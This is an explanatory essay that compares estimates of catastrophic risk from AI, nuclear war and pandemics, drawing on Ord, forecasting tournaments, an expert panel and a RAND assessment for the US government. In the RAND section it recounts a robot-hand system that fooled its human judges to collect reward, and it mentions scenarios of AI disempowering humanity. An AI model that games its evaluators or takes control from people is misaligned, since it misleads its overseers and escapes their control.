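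Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had lost a foundation that supplied about 45% of its funding. He had not rated nuclear war higher in 2020 partly because scientists knew of no way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, which would be less reassuring if arsenals grew.

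Ord saw changes in pandemic risk in both directions. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions and led to surprisingly little spending on defence against future outbreaks, but scientists produced several vaccines within a year. Language models might help more people make dangerous pathogens.

He also called the outlook for AI mixed. Language models had learned a lot about human values from human writing, so the harder problem was getting them to care about those values. The models were not inherently agents, but Ord expected people to build agents from them, which developers have since done. He worried about the race among large technology companies but welcomed the new interest from governments.

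Ord did not publish new numbers. He had rounded most of the originals to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed that much. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war had doubled, his estimate of the existential risk from it would have gone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, well within his margin of error. The table is therefore of little use for tracking whether policy is working.

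### Whose idea of catastrophe

A more basic criticism is that Ord's endpoint depends on contested values. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace this endpoint to what they call the "techno-utopian approach". This combines the hope that technology will transform human nature, the view that morality means maximising total well-being, and a strong priority for the distant future. They posted the first version in 2021, while working at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge.

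Their clearest example is an earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Many people would find it absurd that this definition puts a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress in the same class as extinction by nuclear war.

Ord's definition avoids this by leaving humanity's "potential" open. He proposes that people first make themselves safe and then spend a long time deciding what future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify threats to an undefined potential. They accept that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but expect much less agreement about which surviving societies count as failures.

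They also object to who made the choice. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from very wealthy donors. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes this approach.

Defenders answered that people with different values would reach similar priorities. Suppose someone wants 8 billion ordinary humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and gives each future person 1% of the weight of a living one. With lifespans of 80 years, the future people would count for more than 12 times as much as everyone alive today. This person has a strong reason to prevent extinction, even with no interest in colonising space or redesigning human beings.

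Defenders also said that holding unusual views does not make a small group wrong, and that different moral communities can reasonably specialise in different problems. This is a fair defence of the research, but it is weaker as a case for letting the resulting list guide governments, which must answer to people who never accepted the endpoint it uses to rank risks.

The answer about extinction is convincing but limited. Ord's table does not separate extinction from collapse or dystopia, so readers who care only about extinction cannot tell how much of the 1 in 10 risk from AI is a risk of extinction. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study extinction separately from the ethics of different societies would solve this problem.

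Cremer and Kemp also argue that the method favours speculative hazards, because researchers can rule out the worst scenarios for climate change but not those for AI. Ord's own work partly supports this. He could largely dismiss a runaway greenhouse effect that boils the oceans because a paper in *Nature* had found that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it. Researchers cannot do a similar test on an AI system that does not exist yet. But poor evidence could make Ord's AI figure too low as well as too high.

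### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) divides existential catastrophe from AI into three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but never regain influence over their future. The endpoints involve biological survival, civilisation's capacities and human agency, which "need not share a scale". A catastrophe could kill most people but leave the survivors able to rebuild, while another outcome could leave billions healthy but permanently powerless.

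One can still estimate the chance that at least one of the three endpoints occurs, as Ord in effect did. Because the endpoints may overlap, adding their separate probabilities is not enough. A combined estimate also treats all three as equally bad, a problem that critics had already raised about environmental risks, calling it incommensurability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Ord's 10% for AI consisted of a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of disempowerment, while his 3.3% for engineered pandemics was all extinction. AI would rank above engineered pandemics unless disempowerment counted as less than about a sixth as bad as extinction. Ord's table gives no such breakdown, so readers cannot weight the two outcomes themselves.

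### Colours instead of probabilities

Before Ord's book, Turchin and Denkenberger proposed avoiding probabilities where nobody could measure them. They modelled their scale on the Torino scale, which uses colours to communicate the danger from asteroids. Theirs has six colours, from white to purple, and also covers global catastrophes that humanity would survive. Where good probabilities exist, the colour stands for a range of probabilities over 100 years. Otherwise, experts choose the colour by how much preventive action the risk requires. They can also adjust the colour for severity.

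| Colour | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Red | AI |
| Orange | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, full-scale nuclear war, a large global shortfall in food production |
| Yellow | Natural pandemics, supervolcanic eruptions, global warming |
| Green | Asteroids |

AI ranks first on the scale, as it does in Ord's table, but the relative ratings of the other hazards differ. Nuclear war has the same colour as synthetic biology, although Ord rated engineered pandemics 33 times riskier. Nuclear war also ranks above global warming, although Ord rated the two equally risky. The scale also includes lesser catastrophes, which may explain part of the difference.

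Colours avoid the false precision of a figure such as 1 in 30, and an official can understand them quickly. But like other rankings, they hide the size of the gaps between risks. Choosing a colour by the action required raises another problem, because how much prevention makes sense usually depends on how likely the harm is.

Turchin and Denkenberger reply that for many existential risks the right action hardly depends on the probability. This is plausible for cheap measures such as basic safety research, which would be worth funding whether the risk is Fodor's 0.05% or Ord's 10%. It is much less plausible for halting the development of advanced AI, which someone who accepts Ord's figure could easily support and someone who accepts Fodor's would reject.

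## Forecasters' probabilities for AI, nuclear war and pandemics

Ord's table records one person's judgment. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, put similar questions to 169 people in their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of these, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or related subjects. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, usually no more than two years ahead.

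Earlier estimates were hard to compare because people meant very different things by "AI risk". In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that the organisers spent about six months on definitions. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed over a tenth of humanity within five years, and as extinction if the world's population fell below 5,000. Unlike Ord's endpoint, neither definition covers a permanent dictatorship or a loss of human control that people survive.

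### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

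Accuracy was harder to reward, since nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for correctly predicting other people's answers. Each participant gave a personal forecast and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% could still score well by correctly predicting that most superforecasters would put it below 1%.

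The method assumes that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting events. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, cites evidence that people with high reciprocal scores do better on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which set out the research programme behind the tournament, acknowledged that the gains in information might not extend beyond one to five years.

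These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

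The experts for each hazard specialize in it, with about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons. The last row covers experts of every kind. Climate change has no row, although the tournament included questions on temperatures and green technology.

The forecasts for pathogens have the least support. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the organisers kept these questions out of the main tournament because a detailed discussion of how to kill a tenth of humanity with a virus might help someone do it. Participants answered them in separate surveys and gave no reasons. Seventy-three superforecasters completed the final survey, but only seven biological specialists did, which is too few to give their median much weight. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating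 the risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that its forecasts may be wrong.

### Nuclear war or AI first

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the 2.13% they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures gives a rough estimate of how often they expected a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone, about 18% of the time for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. However, a ratio of two group medians may not match any one forecaster's view.

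The participants' written arguments fit this pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg, many forecasters thought that killing 10% of humanity would require either many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot in the atmosphere cools the climate. Even then, a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and people in the Arctic or on Pacific islands might survive. In the discussions of AI, some argued that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill remote communities. Others described systems that use up resources people need or lower the Earth's temperature until people cannot live on it, neither of which people could escape by living on a remote island.

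A third way to compare the hazards is by expected deaths. The order then depends on how many people a typical catastrophe kills when it stops short of extinction, and the tournament's definition sets only a minimum for that number. The table below applies the superforecasters' medians to a population of 8 billion and assumes the same death toll for both hazards.

| Deaths in a catastrophe short of extinction | Expected deaths from nuclear weapons | Expected deaths from AI | Ranks first |
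|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 37 million | 44 million | AI |
| 1.1 billion | 50 million | 50 million | About equal |
| 1.6 billion | 69 million | 58 million | Nuclear weapons |
| 4 billion | 163 million | 100 million | Nuclear weapons |

If nuclear catastrophes typically kill more than about 14% of humanity, and AI catastrophes kill the same share, nuclear weapons rank first. Anyone who also counts the loss of future generations will put AI first whatever that share is, because extinction then outweighs everything else.

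The period matters too. In the next table, each cell gives the figure for AI and then the figure for nuclear weapons.

| Group and endpoint | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% v 0.5% | 0.73% v 1.83% | 2.13% v 4% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% v 0.001% | 0.03% v 0.01% | 0.38% v 0.074% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 0.35% v 1% | 5% v 3.4% | 12% v 8% |
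| Experts, extinction | 0.02% v 0.02% | 1.1% v 0.12% | 3% v 0.55% |

Nuclear weapons rank first or tie for first in every row before 2030, but AI leads in three of the four rows by 2050. An official planning for the next few years and one planning for the century could therefore draw opposite rankings from the same participants' forecasts.

Ord and the superforecasters both considered AI more likely than nuclear war to end in the worst outcome, but Ord's ratio was 100 to one and the superforecasters' was about five to one. Ord also rated engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, while the superforecasters put them well below it. These differences contradict Hadshar's statement that they agreed on the ratios between the hazards and disagreed only on their absolute size.

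The organisers also asked participants how they would allocate an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers, and both groups gave AI the largest share of each. For a $50 billion budget, participants had to assume that nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of that budget to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests they considered AI underfunded compared with nuclear risk. This fits Hammitt's point that the next dollar is not always best spent on the largest risk.

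### Who the experts were

AI has the highest figure in the experts' column, but AI specialists supplied the AI figures and nuclear specialists the nuclear ones, so the gap between 12% and 8% may partly reflect who answered. The estimate for nuclear catastrophe varied little between groups of experts. Specialists in the other hazards also gave 8%, and general existential-risk experts gave 7.24%.

It may have mattered more for pathogens. Williams reports that every group of experts considered biological risk the least likely of the three human-made hazards to cause extinction. This seems to conflict with the specialists' medians, which put extinction from engineered pathogens at 1% and from nuclear weapons at 0.55%. In groups of seven and 13, changing one or two members could reverse the order.

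The organisers recruited experts through advertisements, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. They also posted a call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long prioritised existential risk. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might end the world.

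Evidence from outside the tournament suggests that the choice of forecasters affects the results for AI in particular. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it. Either way, a sample drawn partly from organisations that study existential risk will probably give higher probabilities of catastrophe than a random sample of AI researchers.

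Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This general tendency raises all the estimates together and need not change their order. But experts and superforecasters gave almost identical figures, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI, so replacing some of the experts with less worried colleagues would probably lower AI's figure more than the others and might move it out of first place.

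### Base rates and near misses

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust it. The best historical evidence was for pathogens. Many teams estimated that the chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had historically been about 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of it happening by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was only 3.63%, and the biological specialists' was 8.14%. Most forecasters had evidently concluded that medicine and public health had made such a pandemic much less likely than the historical rate implied, even though travel and ageing populations would increase the risk.

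Most forecasters put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some used the rule of three, which puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the yearly chance of an event that has not happened in n years. With 77 years of nuclear weapons, that limit is 3.9% a year. It barely constrains a forecast, because it allows a chance of about 95% by 2100.

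Others counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and estimated how likely each had been to end in war. One team admitted that adjusting for near misses this way was "very subjective". Another found that different starting points changed the answer by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

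Forecasters had neither a base rate nor a near miss on that scale for AI. Teams argued about whether progress would continue, whether developers could align advanced systems, and whether people would let AI control critical systems. The organisers observed less disagreement overall about nuclear risk than about AI. This would make sense if even a thin historical record narrows the range of opinion, but the record provides little evidence about the worst case for AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

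### Four months of argument

The tournament paid participants for persuading others, but this had little effect. In the published version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

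Those overestimates lowered their reciprocal scores. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top five AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If a good reciprocal score indicates good judgment, the lower figures deserve more weight. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may already have known one another's views. Misjudging colleagues' views on AI is also weak evidence that a forecaster is wrong about AI itself.

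Several participants blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about a pandemic, then waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of mostly anonymous usernames. The organisers tested this explanation in a smaller study, in which 22 people discussed AI at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. According to Karger, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and largely understood one another's arguments, but their views hardly converged.

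The study also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups together. The most informative question was expected to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of roughly 25. Over 1,000 years, however, the groups' forecasts were much closer. The worried participants gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, a category that included extinction and the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, but in a ranking that stops at 2100 it appears as a disagreement about how large the risk is.

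### Percentages and odds

Karger concedes that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. Most forecasting research concerns questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%, but the tournament's answers were often below 1%.

The public's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of 912 college graduates who answered in percentages, the median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents filled in X in the phrase "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning will kill a given person. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

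| | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI figure as a share of the total | 40% | 50% | |

The follow-up changed the wording and the examples together, so it does not show which mattered more. People who see percentages may think in whole numbers from 1 to 99, while people who have just read about lightning may think in odds of one in millions. Neither set of answers is a very reliable measure of the risk. But AI's share of the total barely changed, which suggests that people can have fairly stable views about which hazard is larger even when they have almost no idea how large any of them is.

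It is unknown whether tournament participants would have reacted the same way. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. However, participants had received other cues from the background material on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

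### The forecasts that came due by 2025

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 tournament questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. AI progressed much faster than both groups had expected. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

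| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but this may not be a good reason to prefer their higher figures for AI risk. They also expected faster change in green technology, where they were less accurate. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

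Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Group medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to use them for the long-range questions as well.

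The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger had expected an unclear result, because a test score in 2024 has little to do with how governments will regulate AI in 2060.

Faster AI progress could still change the ranking, even by the superforecasters' own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe rose by the same factor, it would go from 2.13% to about 9%, more than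 double their figure for nuclear weapons. Nobody asked them for that estimate, so the calculation only shows how much of nuclear war's lead may depend on slow progress in AI.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now tracks such opinions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first time the panel revisited an earlier question. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the current figures on catastrophe, which come from wave 9, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

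The survey kept the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold and five-year window. It asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any source and of one directly caused by AI. Forecasters answered under different assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

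| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | About 67% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the total risk, no other hazard can rank above it, because the others share the remaining third. Under slow progress, the others share about 70%. Nuclear war or pandemics might then rank above AI, but the survey did not divide that share among the individual hazards. AI's rank therefore depends on how fast the technology develops, which the tournament's single figure for AI did not show.

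Combining the two scenarios requires a probability for each. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported this as a plain probability. It changed the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the question had not asked for one. Without an agreed figure, one can work out where the tipping points lie. If the chance of rapid progress is w, and progress is otherwise slow, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is:

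2% + (8% × w)

The probability for AI equals the superforecasters' 2022 figure for nuclear weapons (4%) when w is 25%, and the nuclear specialists' figure (8%) when w is 75%. The comparison is rough because it mixes different groups, surveyed four years apart, and leaves out any scenario between slow and rapid.

Individual experts' forecasts also vary widely around the medians. Across the panel's earlier questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the total variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Surveying more experts would make the median steadier but would not make each expert more certain. The fall from 12% in the tournament to between 2% and 10% in the panel does not show growing optimism, because the two projects asked different experts and the panel's figures assume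 a particular rate of progress.

Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller AI disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The low probabilities of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 were therefore compatible with taking the risk of smaller AI disasters seriously.

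The panel's figures for AI include deaths caused by people deliberately using it as a weapon, as well as deaths from misalignment. Forecasters disagreed about how much of the overall risk to attribute to AI. Those who attributed most of it to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right.

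## The US assessment that declined to rank

Ord and the forecasters tried to put defensible probabilities on AI and other global threats, but the US government's first official comparison of such threats did not include any. Congress ordered the comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a larger act. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists two Republican and two Democratic senators as sponsors of the original bill, which died in the Senate. An early text published by the U.S. Congress assigned the comparison to the President, but the final law assigned it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

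The law, as codified in the U.S. Code, lists six example threats: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "emerging technologies". It doesn't name AI. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) took emerging technologies to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

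RAND's assessment, published in autumn 2024, covers a 30-year period, much shorter than Ord's century. Congress wanted a first report within a year and a new one every ten years after that, but Pielke recommends an update every year or two. His advice matters most for AI, because the researchers ran their main literature search in September 2023, and a ten-year cycle could leave officials relying on it into the 2030s.

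### Four kinds of consequence

Willis and colleagues describe every hazard in the same format, which draws on research into how people perceive risk, including the Carnegie Mellon method. Each chapter starts with pathways, the chains of natural and human events that could end in catastrophe, and then covers four kinds of consequence.

| Consequence | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | Four bands, from millions or fewer to billions or more |
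| Ecosystem instability | Damage to the natural systems people depend on | Intensity, geographic extent and duration |
| Societal instability | Breakdown of economies and governments | Intensity, geographic extent and duration |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings | Intensity, geographic extent and duration |

Each chapter also covers the timing of the risk, how it may change over the next decade, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is.

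The assessment includes the last three kinds of consequence because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still bring society to a halt. This is important for AI because, if people survived but permanently lost control of their future, mortality would be low but the loss of capability would be enormous.

The researchers did not try to measure reduced capability precisely, and they gave no weights for combining the four consequences. Even with a reliable probability for every hazard, the format would not produce a single ranking unless someone decided how many deaths to treat as equivalent to a collapsed government.

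Willis and colleagues also had trouble with the threshold for a catastrophe. A paper submitted to the UN's disaster agency set it at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Cancer roughly meets that threshold every year, killing about 10 million people. Willis's team concluded that the term is meant for new events that might cause civilisation to collapse, but acknowledged that leaving out existing causes of death could affect which hazards governments put first.

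### AI beside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

These are the main findings for the four hazards.

| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise institutions and disempower people | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
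| Pandemics | Mass death and illness, with economic and social disruption | Human activity is raising it; no overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones and laboratory accidents |
| Climate change | Deaths, disruption and damage to ecosystems | Over 90% for warming above 2°C; under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures to 2050, weak for tipping points and knock-on effects |

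The likelihood column cannot be used as a ranking because its entries measure different things. The figures for nuclear war are the chance of a war of any size, and those for climate change are the chance of reaching a certain temperature. Climate change has the highest figure, but the researchers considered 2°C of warming catastrophic only for particular places and regions.

Part of the range for nuclear war comes from compounding small differences over many years. The mathematician Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, and thought it could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 3%. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one war in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is:

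1 − (1 − p)^77

At 1% a year this comes to 54%, the figure that Willis and colleagues report. The ends of Hellman's range give 21% and 90%.

The nuclear chapter also lists estimates from Ord and the forecasting tournament, but it misquotes two of them. It gives Ord's figure as 0.01%, when he wrote 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). It gives the superforecasters' figure for a catastrophe by 2050 as 0.83%, when it was 1.83%. Neither error affects the conclusions, because the researchers did not base them on these estimates.

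The researchers were more definite about extinction, concluding that nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone unless a state built and used weapons for that purpose. If attackers hit each city of at least 10 million people with 50 weapons as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, the fires would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, even on worst-case assumptions. The asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs put at least 750 million tonnes there.

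They expected natural outbreaks to remain the largest pandemic threat over the next decade, and outbreaks like Covid-19 to become two to four times as frequent by 2100. They were much less sure about engineered pathogens. There is little precedent for a large biological attack, and a virus designed to be both lethal and contagious might lose either quality as it mutates.

According to the climate chapter, the probability that the warming now projected for this century threatens civilisation or human survival is "low, but not zero". It also warns that studies of single effects may miss disasters that trigger one another. Pielke reads the chapter less cautiously, as finding that climate change is not an existential risk.

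AI differs from the other hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. Willis and colleagues compare it to pouring petrol on a fire. Malicious people could use it to plan an attack, or it could influence critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals. For example, a faulty AI warning system could lead a head of state to believe that enemy missiles were on their way. If that started a nuclear war, the deaths could count under either AI or nuclear weapons.

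The chapter gives several examples of how misalignment arises, including a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball and had a person judge whether it had succeeded. The system learned to maximise its reward by placing the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

The researchers gave much less space to the possibility that a highly capable AI system takes control from humanity. They called its likelihood over 100 years unknowable and found no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30. They described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

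### Two reasons for not comparing probabilities

The first reason was a lack of evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and the last was long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could cause very rapid climate change. The researchers would have little confidence in any figure for such risks, so they thought asking experts for careful estimates would not help enough.

The US assessment described AI risk as deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts do not know or cannot agree on how the relevant systems work, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the outcomes. All three problems apply to AI, because experts disagree about how fast it will improve, how likely a catastrophe is, and how bad it would be if humanity lost control of AI but survived.

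Research could reduce some of this uncertainty, but the assessment obscures that by using "epistemic" for things that nobody can know. Risk analysts usually use the word for gaps in knowledge that more evidence could fill, and much of the uncertainty about how AI systems behave comes from such gaps.

A lack of evidence is a good reason to avoid precise figures, but a wide range can still be informative. The researchers reported a range for nuclear war that covers almost everything from 0% to 80%. They could have done the same for AI, and they quoted surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2% to 5%.

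Their second reason was that the hazards come from very different processes. Asteroids follow orbits that astronomers can calculate. Pandemics and nuclear war depend on human behaviour but have a history. AI is a new technology that people are developing for its benefits. The researchers thought comparing such hazards mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

The risks arise from different processes, which is a reason to publish more than a probability but a weaker reason to leave the probability out. The common format works well because it shows officials where each chain of events might be broken, which no single number would show. But a health ministry can compare how many people die from heart disease and road accidents, even though these also arise from different processes.

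### Geographic extent against quality of evidence

Willis and colleagues chart the hazards instead of ranking them. One axis shows how far the consequences would spread, from regional to global, and the other shows how good the evidence is. They place the hazards by judgment and link each part of the chart to a way of managing risk.

| Part of the chart | Examples | Recommended approach |
|---|---|---|
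| Regional, good evidence | Small asteroids, storms made worse by climate change | Use and test existing emergency plans |
| Global, good evidence | Natural pandemics, large asteroids | Plan with other countries |
| Weak evidence | Unaligned artificial general intelligence, intentional pandemics, extreme climate change | Do research and test strategies against many scenarios |

The chart places unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a misaligned system that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of mental tasks, at the global end, with weak evidence. It shows the effects of AI on other risks, such as nuclear war, separately.

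The chart is useful for choosing how to plan, but it does not show likelihood. Large asteroids and natural pandemics appear in the same part of the chart, although an asteroid big enough to devastate the planet hits Earth about once every 10 million years, and influenza killed at least 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

It also cannot show whether a risk is growing. The assessment is inconsistent about whether the risk from AI is. Its text says the uncertainty is too large to determine with any confidence how the risk will change over the next decade, but a table lists the risk as increasing.

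### The order implied by a budget

The government still has to choose which risks to spend money on, even if it doesn't publish a ranking. Suppose it has money for only one of two programmes that cost the same. One would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the other would do the same for nuclear war. An official who considers the catastrophes equally bad and funds the nuclear programme to save the most lives is assuming that nuclear catastrophe is at least as likely as AI catastrophe. Nobody else can examine that assumption without a published estimate.

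Willis and colleagues favour measures that help against many hazards, such as stronger public institutions and civil defence. This leaves fewer hard choices but does not remove them, since, as they note, a system for deflecting asteroids would be of little use against anything else. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable", because nobody knows what society would be recovering from. General disaster planning may therefore help less against an AI catastrophe than against the other hazards.

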